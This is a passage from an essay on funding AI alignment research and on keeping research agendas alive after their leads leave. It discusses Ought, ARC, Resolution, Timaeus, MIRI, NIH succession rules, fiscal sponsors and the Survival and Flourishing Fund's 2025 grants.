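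According to the 2018 write-up, Ought expected to move towards more empirical work and applications, depending on its results. Its original agenda, factored cognition research, later gave way to Elicit, an AI tool that helps people find and read research papers. This happened even though Ought had employees, several funders and its founder, Stuhlmüller, who was still co-writing an account of its aims in April 2022.

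This is hard to call a simple failure, because Ought had wanted from the beginning to use machine learning to help people think, and a research assistant fits that mission. If Stuhlmüller judged that building a tool would teach him more than further experiments, general support let him act on that without asking permission. A funder that mainly wanted to know whether factored cognition worked got less than it might have hoped. Restricting the money to that question would have forced a discussion before the change, but might also have kept the team on a method its founder no longer thought was the best use of its time.

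### Teams that lost or replaced their leads

By contrast, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 after both of its leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The team worked on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A lack of colleagues or salaries can't explain why it ended, since the researchers worked for a large company. The company could still decide not to keep the team together.

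Superalignment's closure is weaker evidence about philanthropic grants than it may seem, because the team was a department of OpenAI and no outside funder had a contract to keep it open. A foundation can promise several years of money and name the work it wants to support. But if it gives general support, the recipient's management is about as free to drop the work as OpenAI was. Other researchers still work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that people can't easily check on their own.

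The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies ways to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, is the closest example of a team that kept its agenda through a change of lead. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook succeeded him. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) still described its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI systems, so its broad subject stayed the same.

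That is encouraging, but only a partial success by the definition of continuity used here. An executive director may run an organisation without setting its research direction, and a subject as broad as conflict between AI systems can contain several agendas. To tell whether the original agenda continued, a funder would have to compare the papers from before and after the change and ask who now chooses the problems, rather than rely on the centre's own description of its work.

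### When the whole team moves

An agenda and its lead can move to a new organization together, as they did with Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that launched in 2026 as Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and colleagues from the institute's Alignment Team. They joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit whose alignment research applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

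Timaeus had begun with a much smaller grant. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (Manifund, 2026) reports that four people distributing money through Manifund's programme gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund now values that contribution at $7.6 million, though it made the calculation while raising money for the same programme. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, and several of its other leaders moved to Resolution. The team could pursue the same agenda there, whereas Ought changed its agenda while keeping its name.

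Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The published conditions reward growth but don't cover what would happen if Irving or Murfet left. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, although Resolution wants to add others. By comparison, FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, listed Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

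Resolution's structure may still give some protection. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A handful of research directors will set the direction of their areas, hire their own people and report to Irving. If a director leaves, colleagues in the same area will know the work, and people in neighbouring areas may know parts of it. The founders are also interested in amplification, a method close to what Ought studied, so research on it could continue in an organisation that never employed Ought's team.

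The same structure leaves each agenda dependent on its director. Resolution has said that its final research areas will depend on which directors join. Under that policy, it could replace a departing director with the best available researcher, even one who wants to study something else. A large team may therefore continue alignment research while dropping one of its agendas.

Large team grants can also make small agendas elsewhere less secure. Resolution offers pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, and its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could help start other organisations. They also have no current plans to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship. If Resolution hired the hypothetical theorist, she might gain colleagues and a much better chance of finishing her proof. But if she joined to work on another problem,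 her old funder would face the same loss as if she had gone to a company.

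## Can a grant provide for a successor?

A succession condition says what happens to the money and the work if the lead leaves. It costs much less than funding a team. For the theorist on $150,000 a year, it would mean a few paragraphs in the grant letter and some hours each month to keep her notes in order. Without the condition, the funder has to negotiate with her after she has accepted another job, when she has little time and no obligation to help.

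| Term | What it secures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of departure | Time to talk to the lead and look for a successor | The lead falls ill, or hides a job search to protect the stipend |
| Named deputy | Someone the funder can call on the first day | The deputy leaves too, or never learned the work |
| Approval of a replacement | A chance to turn down someone unsuitable | Nobody at the funder understands the agenda well enough to judge |
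| Paid handover | Some of the lead's time for teaching | The new employer forbids it, or there is nobody to teach |
| Release of notes and code | A record of failed attempts as well as results | A stranger can't follow the notes, or co-authors object to their release |
| Return or reassignment of unspent money | Pay for a successor, or a refund | Little money is left, or the refund ends the work |

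A badly written grant discourages the lead from giving early notice. If her pay stops when she announces she is leaving, she will sensibly wait until she has signed her new contract. The funder can remove that incentive by promising to pay her through the notice period.

Little money is available for a handover. When the theorist leaves after eight months, $50,000 of her grant is unspent. Two months of full-time handover would use $25,000 and leave enough to pay a successor at the same rate for two more months. The same $25,000 would pay the theorist for one day a week over ten months, if her new employer agreed. That would probably work better, since a successor only discovers most of their questions by trying to do the research.

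A funder could hold back the last month's $12,500 until the theorist delivers her notes. It could easily check that the files exist, but not that they would make sense to anyone else. To test that better, it could ask an outside researcher to reconstruct one of her failed proofs from the notes alone, while the theorist is still there.

A plain refund clause protects the funder's money but doesn't help the agenda continue. The funder could instead reserve the balance for a successor for a fixed period, such as three months, and take it back if no one suitable applies. But if the lead resigns in the last month of a grant, almost no money will be left to reserve, so the funder would also have to be willing to consider a new application from the successor.

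### How government funders replace a lead

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually pays a university or research institute. It names the principal investigator, the scientist responsible for the project, in the notice of award. Under NIH's *Prior Approval Requirements*, the institution needs permission if that person withdraws, is absent for three months or more, or cuts their time on the project by at least 25% from the approved level. Successive smaller cuts count toward the 25%.

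The institution must promptly propose a replacement to NIH, with a scientific justification, a biographical sketch and any changes to the project's scope or budget. If NIH finds the proposal unacceptable, it may suspend or terminate the grant. An institution that can't find anyone suitable can ask to end the project rather than appoint someone merely to keep the money.

NIH also requires investigators, including a successor, to get approval before changing a project's aims, although they can generally change their methods without asking. Ought's general support did not require approval for a change in aims.

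The rules are different when investigators want to take their work to a new institution. If the original institution gives up the grant, NIH can let the same investigator continue the project at the new one for the rest of the approved period. It can skip a fresh peer review if the research objectives stay much the same and the new facilities are adequate. Alignment funders could copy this distinction, because a lead who changes employers creates a different problem from one who abandons the agenda. But NIH does not allow grants to be transferred to individuals, and many alignment theorists hold their grants as individuals.

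The National Science Foundation, which supports much of the non-medical research at American universities, also has to approve a new principal investigator. Howard University's *Changes in Key Personnel* says that a change typically needs the sponsor's approval, and gives thresholds of three months or, for most sponsors, 25% of the project period. The University of Louisville's *Change in Status/Effort on Sponsored Projects* applies NIH's rule to every sponsor's grants unless the sponsor's own terms are stricter. An alignment funder that paid for a project there would get an early-warning rule without having to write one.

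Investment funds have a harsher version, the key-person clause. Typically, if a named partner leaves or stops giving the fund enough time, the managers can't make new investments until the investors accept a replacement or agree to carry on without one. A research funder could pause hiring after a lead left while still paying existing staff. The pause would limit waste, though a long one would give those staff a reason to leave.

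All of these rules give the funder the right to be told about a replacement and to refuse it. Universities can comply with them routinely, so they are practical, but compliance isn't evidence that the replacements did the work well.

### The emeritus award

In February 2015, NIH asked scientists what they thought of a possible "emeritus award" that would pay for handovers. According to the AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, the award would help with succession planning for senior investigators who wanted to move to a new position. Sally Rockey, who ran NIH's outside grants, said it would help them close their laboratories and pass their work, knowledge and resources to junior colleagues. Chemistry World's *NIH considers creating a transition award for senior investigators* reported that early responses were mostly negative and named Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH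 institute, among the critics.

Many early-career scientists saw the award as a way to keep paying less productive researchers until retirement. The American Society for Cell Biology's *Generational Warfare Erupts in Comments on NIH's "Gentle Into That Good Night" Grants* reported that Rockey's blog post had more than 141 comments within days. A minority defended the idea as humane and sensible.

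The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB, 2015) also opposed the award in its formal response. It argued that economic incentives usually benefit the people who receive the money, so senior scientists would gain, while any effect on junior faculty would be hard to detect, even if NIH required recipients to mentor junior faculty.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become a grant programme. *A Response to the NIH RFI "Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce"* (2015), one of the submissions, noted that few people had answered the formal request. In June, NIH (2015) announced that Rockey was leaving, but there is no sign the two were connected.

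The biochemists' objection applies more strongly to alignment research. A retiring professor may need the money, but a theorist who leaves for a company often gets a raise, and other researchers might resent a funder paying her to go. The funder could address this by spending most of the handover budget on the successor's salary for the months when the two overlap, and paying the lead only for the hours she spends teaching. The biochemists also thought money would have an effect if it went to the successor.

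### What alignment funders publish

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and its 2016 page for the Center for Human-Compatible AI contain no succession condition. Neither do the Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups of one grant each to Collman, Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner, or Resolution's announcement of its grant. None of these documents comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None is a signed grant agreement either, and private agreements may well contain terms that the funders don't advertise. Still, the documents suggest that applicants did not have to discuss succession to get money.

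The UK AI Security Institute says the fund it created, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) but set no public terms for a lead's departure.

The project's cost guidance from the UK AI Security Institute provides for payment directly to the host organisation, so when a researcher resigns, the money is already with an institution that could employ someone else. However, the fund has no single set of terms. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology uses its *Grant Funding Agreement* as the standard contract for projects it pays for, and the other funders in the coalition may use different agreements. Two grantees in the same round could then have different obligations if their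 leads left.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another UK government funder, publishes a template for grants to individuals. A grantee who signs it can't change the funded activities without ARIA's written agreement and can't unreasonably refuse changes the agency asks for. This gives ARIA strong control over the subject of the research, but that control is of little use when the only person on the grant has left.

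### The Alignment Research Center without its founder

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest case of an alignment theory group that kept working after its lead left. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, and it became known for being unusually theoretical, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there. ARC's first report was on "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to train an AI system to report its internal beliefs honestly.

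Axios (2024) reported on 16 April that Christiano would become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he would design and run tests of the most advanced models. Jacob Hilton, who had worked with him as a researcher at ARC, became ARC's executive director. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and had previously worked at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. ARC's project on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities had already become a separate organisation, METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

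The dates below come mainly from LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a list of posts by and about the group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge |
| November 2022 | ARC releases a paper on estimating quantities without a full proof |
| April 2024 | Christiano joins the US government |
| September and October 2024 | Mark Xu and Gabriel Wu write about estimating rare failures, and Hilton about ARC's overall plan |
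| April and May 2025 | David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, publishes three posts on obstacles to the agenda |
| November 2025 | ARC reports progress on a narrower goal |
| January 2026 | Hilton publishes a set of very small neural networks that nobody has fully explained |
| August 2026 | Christiano announces his return |

Under Hilton, ARC tested its methods for examining a model's internals on small language models. They did better than simple random sampling but worse than sophisticated methods that used only the model's outputs. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, according to *Low probability estimation*, an account of a presentation by Hilton. A 2025 ARC job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, still described the high-level agenda by reference to the 2021 report.

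The narrower goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to estimate, from a model's structure, how often the model behaves catastrophically. If it does so on one input in a trillion, testers who try inputs at random will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is one in 10¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples, whereas random sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

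From such examples, ARC arrived at a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. If testers run a model on *n* random inputs and average the results, their expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *n*. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method can do at least this well on average in about the same running time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The method must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. According to the 2025 post, the new focus had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since the writer first interned at ARC in 2022.

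By mid-2026, some of the earlier questions were still central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, while others were getting little attention. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, described the search for structural reasons behind surprising behaviour as one of the oldest parts of the agenda. Work on detecting when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons had mostly been set aside. The group had also recently spent very little time on what an AI system should be aligned to. Winer thought this was the most neglected part, because few people understood both ARC's methods and the wider field.

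This meets the definition of continuity used here. Competent people kept working on the agenda's questions for more than two years, though they changed the order in which they approached them. They also made the agenda easier for outsiders to join. Winer noted that academics in different fields could each take on estimation problems for the kinds of functions they knew best. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also announced that it had started the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms. People who work on these problems learn part of the agenda without joining ARC's staff.

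This case is an imperfect test because Christiano never fully left the research. An ARC post from before his return was announced lists him as a collaborator on the results it reports. Hilton would have had a harder time if Christiano had died or fallen out with his colleagues. Nothing public suggests that a grant condition played any part in the succession. ARC had an experienced colleague ready to take over, and it could keep employing researchers.

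Christiano is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center again, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. The center lists both among its five full-time researchers. Christiano also works one day a week for the US government and has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, where he sits on the safety and security committee. If a funder had paid for his full-time work under NIH's rule, one day in five would be a 20% reduction, just below the threshold, and the board work could take him past it. A funder that asked to hear only about resignations would not be told about this sort of gradual change.

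### A fund that declined to name a successor

The Long-Term Future Fund faced the same choice about its own future in 2026, when its managers decided to step back. EA Funds could have hired new managers and kept the name, but the outgoing head argued against this in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. An entirely new team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. Giving the Transformative AI Fund its own name would lead donors and applicants to treat it as a new effort and let its head, Lowe Lundin, build his own record.

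About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They kept the final decisions on that share and planned to distribute it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund as a seed grant so that it could start making grants before raising money elsewhere.

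The outgoing head justified the split by citing what donors had been promised. He argued that they had trusted certain managers with their money, so those managers should decide where most of it went. He also didn't want to lower the fund's standards just to spend the balance quickly. One commenter accepted the plan but noted that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, because the field is so small. Lightcone had waived its 5% fee on the transfer, but the waiver did not address these conflicts of interest.

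The managers used several of the terms a funder might put in a grant, without pretending that someone else could supply their judgement. They reassigned unspent money, passed most applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had given permission, and arranged a handover in which the outgoing head would advise the new fund.

Their reasons for leaving also explain why the fund would have been hard to hand over. It had relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because the outgoing head thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with such work to form deep views of it. This gave the fund well-informed managers, but their other work competed for their time. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons.

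### Finding someone who wants the work

The main objection to succession conditions is that a funder can require a replacement but can't supply one who believes in the agenda. In guidance archived in 2009, NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases (NIAID) told staff to check whether a proposed investigator had enough expertise and time, but not whether the person thought the project's central idea was right. This gap may matter less for a clinical trial with a fixed protocol than for alignment theory, where the lead chooses new problems every few weeks and a successor who thinks the agenda is hopeless will soon choose problems outside it.

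The objection holds for conditions that require the recipient to appoint a successor. An organisation that would otherwise lose the money might pick whoever was available, and that person could write acceptable reports for a year without advancing the agenda. This would be worse than a refund, because the funder would be paying for the appearance of continuity and would take longer to notice that the work had ended.

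A condition that only reserves money avoids this problem. It gives someone who already wants to continue the work a salary, the lead's notes and a chance to ask questions. If nobody comes forward within three months, the funder gets its money back. The lack of candidates would be only weak evidence about the agenda, since three months is a short time to find someone who can understand a specialised theory and is free to move.

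The successor doesn't have to share the lead's optimism. Matolcsi knew ARC's agenda from the inside and wrote at length about its obstacles, and ARC pointed its own readers to his posts. A successor with that knowledge and those doubts could usefully test the assumption most likely to fail. A funder should ask candidates whether they think the agenda's questions are worth answering and what result would make them stop, and should prefer someone who can answer both to a loyal colleague who can't.

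The hypothetical theorist works alone, so even a well-written condition might not produce a successor. The funder would probably end up with a partial refund and notes that another mathematician could read. If she had a colleague like Hilton, the same terms would let that person start at once, with a salary and the right to call her.

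## What does a host institution preserve?

The hypothetical theorist with the $150,000 grant had no employer. When she left for a company, nobody was responsible for her files or her unspent $50,000, and there was no post to advertise. A host institution would have handled some of this, but how much depends on the kind of institution.

| Host | What usually stays when the lead goes | What may still go | Customary charge |
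|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor | Accounts, contracts, charity status and unspent money | Everyone who understands the work | About 5–10% of the grant |
| Research nonprofit | The same, plus shared files and sometimes colleagues who know the agenda | The colleagues' interest in the agenda, or management's | Part of the organisation's own budget |
| University | The same, plus students until they graduate and sometimes a post to refill | The post, if the department prefers another subject | Often 10–15% on foundation grants, and more than 50% of direct costs on many US government grants |

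These charges are approximate because each contract sets its own. For the theorist to receive $150,000, a funder would have to pay about $161,000 through a sponsor that kept 7%, $172,500 through a university that added 15%, or $225,000 through one that added 50%.

A fiscal sponsor receives the grant, pays the researcher and keeps the books. The day after the theorist resigned, its staff could have told the funder how much money remained, but not which step of the proof she was stuck on. They could have held the money during a search, and a successor could have started without setting up a charity. That is useful for $11,000 a year, but the funder would still have had to find the successor.

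A research nonprofit can preserve more of the agenda if its other staff study related questions, as Jacob Hilton did at the Alignment Research Center before he took over from Paul Christiano. A university's doctoral students may spend another two or three years on the agenda because their theses depend on it. The university may also refill the lead's post, but the department will choose by its own standards, and few departments would advertise for a specialist in one person's alignment theory.

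### Who owns the work and the money

Ownership of the work depends on the agreement between the researcher and the host. In one common form of fiscal sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the researchers and normally owns what they produce. In another, the researcher stays legally separate, receives the money from the sponsor as a grant, and normally owns the work. Many universities let academics keep the copyright in their papers but claim their patents.

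Unspent money usually stays with the host, which must use it for the purpose the funder agreed to. The lead can't take it to a new employer without permission. A funder that gave the host general support has little say over what is left, but one that paid for a named project can normally insist that the host spend the money on that project or return it.

By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release all their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions for work that publication might make less effective, such as tamper-detecting components. Ownership of the results therefore matters less, because a successor at another institution could copy and build on the released papers and code without asking the former lead or the host. But an open licence doesn't require anyone to write down the failed proofs, which are what a successor is most likely to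 lack.

### A funder that requires a host

The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money to an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, and the researcher needs an agreement with the sponsor before applying. The sponsor therefore handles much of the legal work that made individual grants awkward for the Long-Term Future Fund. The requirement also means that every grant involves an institution that will still exist if the researcher leaves.

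The requirement doesn't extend the funding. Anyone who wants more money must submit a new application, and an earlier grant doesn't guarantee another. A full round takes six to eight months. The theorist's $50,000 would pay a successor at her rate for four months, so it would run out before a new grant could replace it, even if the successor applied on the first day.

The fund's Speculation Grants are a partial remedy. These are early awards made by trusted people whom Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Only applications with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed consideration in the full round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A successor who already had the theorist's host could apply immediately, at any time of year, and might receive enough money to last until the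 main decision.

### The theory programmes of 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 recipient organisations, so the average is about $386,000 each. The table shows five theoretical alignment programmes among them.

| Programme | Who receives the money | Recommended | Speculation Grant | Stated purpose |
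|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Lightcone Infrastructure | $258,000 | $200,000 | Research led by Wentworth |
| James Payor | Good Forever Foundation | $202,000 | $210,000 | Research led by Payor |
| Eisenstat Research Program | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (half) and Ashgro (half) | $593,000 | $20,000 | The programme |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Ashgro | $140,000 | $50,000 | The laboratory |
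| Timaeus | Timaeus Research | $276,000 | $70,000 | The organisation |

The fund deducts an early Speculation Grant from the final recommendation, unless the grant was larger than the recommendation. Payor's was larger, so he was due $210,000 in total. Wentworth had about three-quarters of his money approved before the round finished, while Sam Eisenstat's programme had only 3%.

The announcement lists four grants under theorists' names: Wentworth, Payor, Eisenstat and David Lorell, whose separate grant was $230,000. The grants total about $1.28 million, or 3.7% of the round. That is a small part of Tallinn's giving, but it may be most of a year's income for the researchers.

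The grants' stated purposes matter more for continuity than which institution hosts them. Lightcone Infrastructure holds Wentworth's money for research that he leads. If he took a job elsewhere, the charity would still have the balance, but on a plain reading of the purpose it couldn't pay a successor without asking Tallinn first. Eisenstat's grant supports a programme, so a colleague could continue it under the same wording, even though the programme has his name. The award letters may contain more detail than the public list. Still, a funder that wants an agenda to outlast its lead could make that more likely, at no cost, by naming the research questions in the grant's purpose.

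Wentworth's grant also shows how a sponsor can help a researcher with charity rules. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund passed one of his grants to a private funder because it was worried about those rules. Four years later Lightcone, a charity, was receiving money for the same kind of broad research. Lightcone has to make sure the spending is charitable, but Wentworth can still choose which problems to work on.

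CORAL pursues Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once paid part of her stipend, but by 2025 Ashgro was receiving the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money for her laboratory. Kosoy has led the agenda throughout, with support from more than one institution.

Timaeus was its own host, with its own charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant was for that charity's general support, so the leaders who moved to Resolution in 2026 had no automatic right to take the money with them. The charity could keep its accounts and legal standing but lose much of the knowledge that had attracted the grant.

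Only $70,000 of the Timaeus recommendation was unconditional. The other $206,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add 75 cents to each dollar that Timaeus raised from other donors by 30 September 2026, so Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 to claim all of it. Matching pushes an organisation to find several funders, which protects it if one withdraws. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge also scored better in the evaluation. None of the four entries named after theorists had one. A lone researcher would have to stop doing research to raise the money, and few sponsors would raise it for them.

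A shared host can also put many projects at risk at once. Eight entries in the 2025 list, together worth about $1.9 million, name Ashgro as the recipient of some or all of the money. If Ashgro closed or had a legal problem, those projects would all need a new sponsor at about the same time. Nothing suggests that this is likely, but a funder who supports eight agendas may be relying on one host for all of them.

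### Reapplying to different evaluators

A successor who stays at the same host still has to persuade the funder again, and often the people deciding are different. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators, with six on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks. The fund combined their valuations through the S-Process and added an artificial evaluator that averaged them all with equal weight.

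This method suits unusual theory, because the fund designed it to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone mildly likes. Yet an agenda can come to depend on one enthusiastic evaluator as well as on its lead, and it could lose its funding after a good year if that evaluator isn't on the next panel. The three freedom-track evaluators accounted for $195,000 of the $276,000 recommended for Timaeus, and for 97% of MIRI's own grant of $1.6 million.

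The evaluators also have little time to learn an agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them only to skim each eligible application. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he worked well over the required hours as an evaluator and still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. A successor with no reputation will probably do badly under those conditions, but a host whose name the evaluators recognise may help.

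Some memory carries over between rounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says he has now taken part four times, and the fund can show old applications to the evaluators of later rounds. But some evaluators appear to be new. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes himself as one of the six main-track evaluators for 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* says its writer is also evaluating applications. Neither was among the nine people the fund named for 2025, though three others stayed anonymous. A new panel puts continuity at risk, but its members may also find it easier to stop paying for a failed agenda because they have no past decision to defend.

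The amount of money also changes. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023, including $9.6 million organised by another programme, Lightspeed Grants. The total fell by more than 40% to about $24 million in 2024, then recovered to about $35 million in 2025. A research nonprofit with reserves can keep paying its staff through a year like 2024, but a sponsor normally keeps each project's money separate and can't use one project's balance to cover another's shortfall.

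A larger funding budget in 2025 would have added more to a group's grant than to a lone theorist's. To interest other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated what the evaluators would have recommended with more money. With another $15 million, Timaeus Research would have received an extra $450,000, and Good Forever Foundation, Payor's host, an extra $40,000. The difference may reflect the limit on what one person can usefully spend in a year rather than the quality of Payor's research, since having a host doesn't turn a one-person application into a plan for a team.

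The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $14 million to $28 million through the three tracks open to alignment research. The rest was for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The fund planned to announce its main recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. Comparing the recommendations with the 2025 list can show whose funding continued, but a missing name would be hard to interpret because the researcher may not have applied, may have moved to another organisation, as the Timaeus leaders did, or may have had a less sympathetic panel.

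### Eisenstat's programme and MIRI

MIRI was for many years the main institutional home of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to reason about itself. Eisenstat worked on it there. MIRI was close to an ideal host for a theorist, because colleagues understood the questions and management had built the organisation around those questions.

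In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication first and stopped running its agent foundations team, because its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Nobody had refuted the team's mathematics, but researchers who disagreed with the decision had to find support elsewhere.

Part of the work did find support. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, more than twice its grant to Wentworth. Half was to go to Ashgro and half, about $296,500, to MIRI, so MIRI still had a role in paying for agent foundations after giving it up as a priority. MIRI may have employed some of the people involved or only held money for them, as a sponsor would. The fund published the split without giving a reason.

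Two of the six main-track evaluators that year, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI leaders who knew Eisenstat's work at first hand. The published figures combine the evaluators on each track, so they don't show whether either man supported the programme or recused himself. Support also came from the freedom track, which recommended $195,000.

Work also continued on other questions from the team. Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI too, was still studying tiling agents in 2025, and he wasn't the only person publishing on them. This is some evidence of continuity, but a grant and a short list of papers can't show how much of the old programme survived.

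This agenda lost its host but kept its leads, whereas hosting is supposed to guard against the loss of leads. The researchers took the work with them, and a sponsor gave them a way to receive money. If Eisenstat had left, neither Ashgro's accounts nor MIRI's would have shown a successor what to prove next.

A research nonprofit can preserve an agenda after its lead leaves because its staff have views about research, but those views may also lead them to end the agenda while the lead still wants to pursue it. A fiscal sponsor can't judge whether agent foundations is worth doing, so it is unlikely to cancel the work on those grounds, but it also can't continue the work without the lead.

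### When the host closes

A university can end work that has both money and willing researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied risks to human survival and other long-term questions for 19 years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million. Much of that money went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had limited capacity to process new appointments and then, from 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

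Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, thought it shared the blame because it had put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university. The institute relied on two- or three-year contracts, which let it take chances on unusual people. These contracts may also have made it easier to close, because the faculty could wind it down without dismissing anyone. Many of its research topics survived in newer organisations, some of which its former members had helped to start.

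A funder can agree with the host in advance on what happens if the host gives up the project. The grant agreement could require several months' notice and let the researchers take the remaining money, notes and code to another eligible host. The US National Institutes of Health already allows a similar move between institutions. Without such a term, a host that no longer wants the project may still control its funding.

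A sponsor with an exit term is probably enough for someone who works alone, as the hypothetical theorist did. A university or research nonprofit would cost more or have more power over her work, and would make the agenda more likely to survive her departure only if it already employed people who wanted to study her questions.

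## What does paying for a second researcher buy?

If nobody at the hypothetical theorist's host wants to study her questions, a funder can pay for someone who does. At her rate of $150,000 a year, this doubles the cost of the agenda. The new hire may turn out to be an assistant, who speeds up the lead's work, or a second researcher, who could continue it without her. The funder will find it hard to tell which at first, because any new colleague spends the first months learning.

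An assistant runs the lead's experiments, checks proofs and drafts papers. When the lead leaves, the assistant has nobody to tell them what to try next. James Bernardi's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was closer to paying for an assistant, since Michael Cohen chose him to work on demonstrations of Cohen's own ideas. A second researcher may spend most days on the same tasks but could also decide what the agenda should attempt next year. Funders can't tell the two apart by the lead's praise, because leads praise good assistants too.

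### Tests a funder can apply

The easiest test is whether the second researcher has published on the agenda without the lead. Checking takes ten minutes, but the result can mislead in both directions. The lead may have supplied the idea for a paper that has only the second researcher's name on it, and a very able second researcher may prefer to write everything jointly.

A better test is whether the junior researcher has chosen a problem independently. The funder can ask the lead and the junior separately where their last three problems came from, and compare the answers. It can also ask the junior for a two-page plan for the year after the lead leaves. A plan that repeats the lead's current list or has nothing to do with the agenda is a bad sign.

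The third test is whether the second researcher has ever corrected the lead's work. Someone who has found a real error understands the agenda well enough to do more than follow it, and a lead who accepted the correction has probably been teaching them as a colleague rather than directing them as an employee. Hardly anyone will pass these tests in the first year, so the first or second renewal is a better time to apply them.

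### Wentworth and Lorell

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended separate grants for John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000), both through Lightcone Infrastructure. The fund's AI evaluator recommended slightly more for Lorell ($40,000) than for Wentworth ($30,000). Lorell also had $130,000 approved early as a Speculation Grant. His pay doesn't depend on Wentworth's grant, so it could continue if Wentworth left. But the stated purpose of Lorell's grant is research he leads on any subject, so it doesn't commit him to the agenda.

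Wentworth and Lorell both work on natural abstractions, the theory of shared concepts that Wentworth originated. Two agents can make identical predictions about an environment but explain it with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables must be a function of the other's.

A box of gas shows roughly what the conditions require. An observer can estimate the temperature from either half of the box, and once she knows it, the left half gives her no further help in predicting the right. Write *X* and *Y* for the two halves and Λ for the temperature. The conditions are then

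- *I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ) ≤ ε (mediation)
- *I*(*X*; Λ | *Y*) ≤ ε and *I*(*Y*; Λ | *X*) ≤ ε (redundancy)

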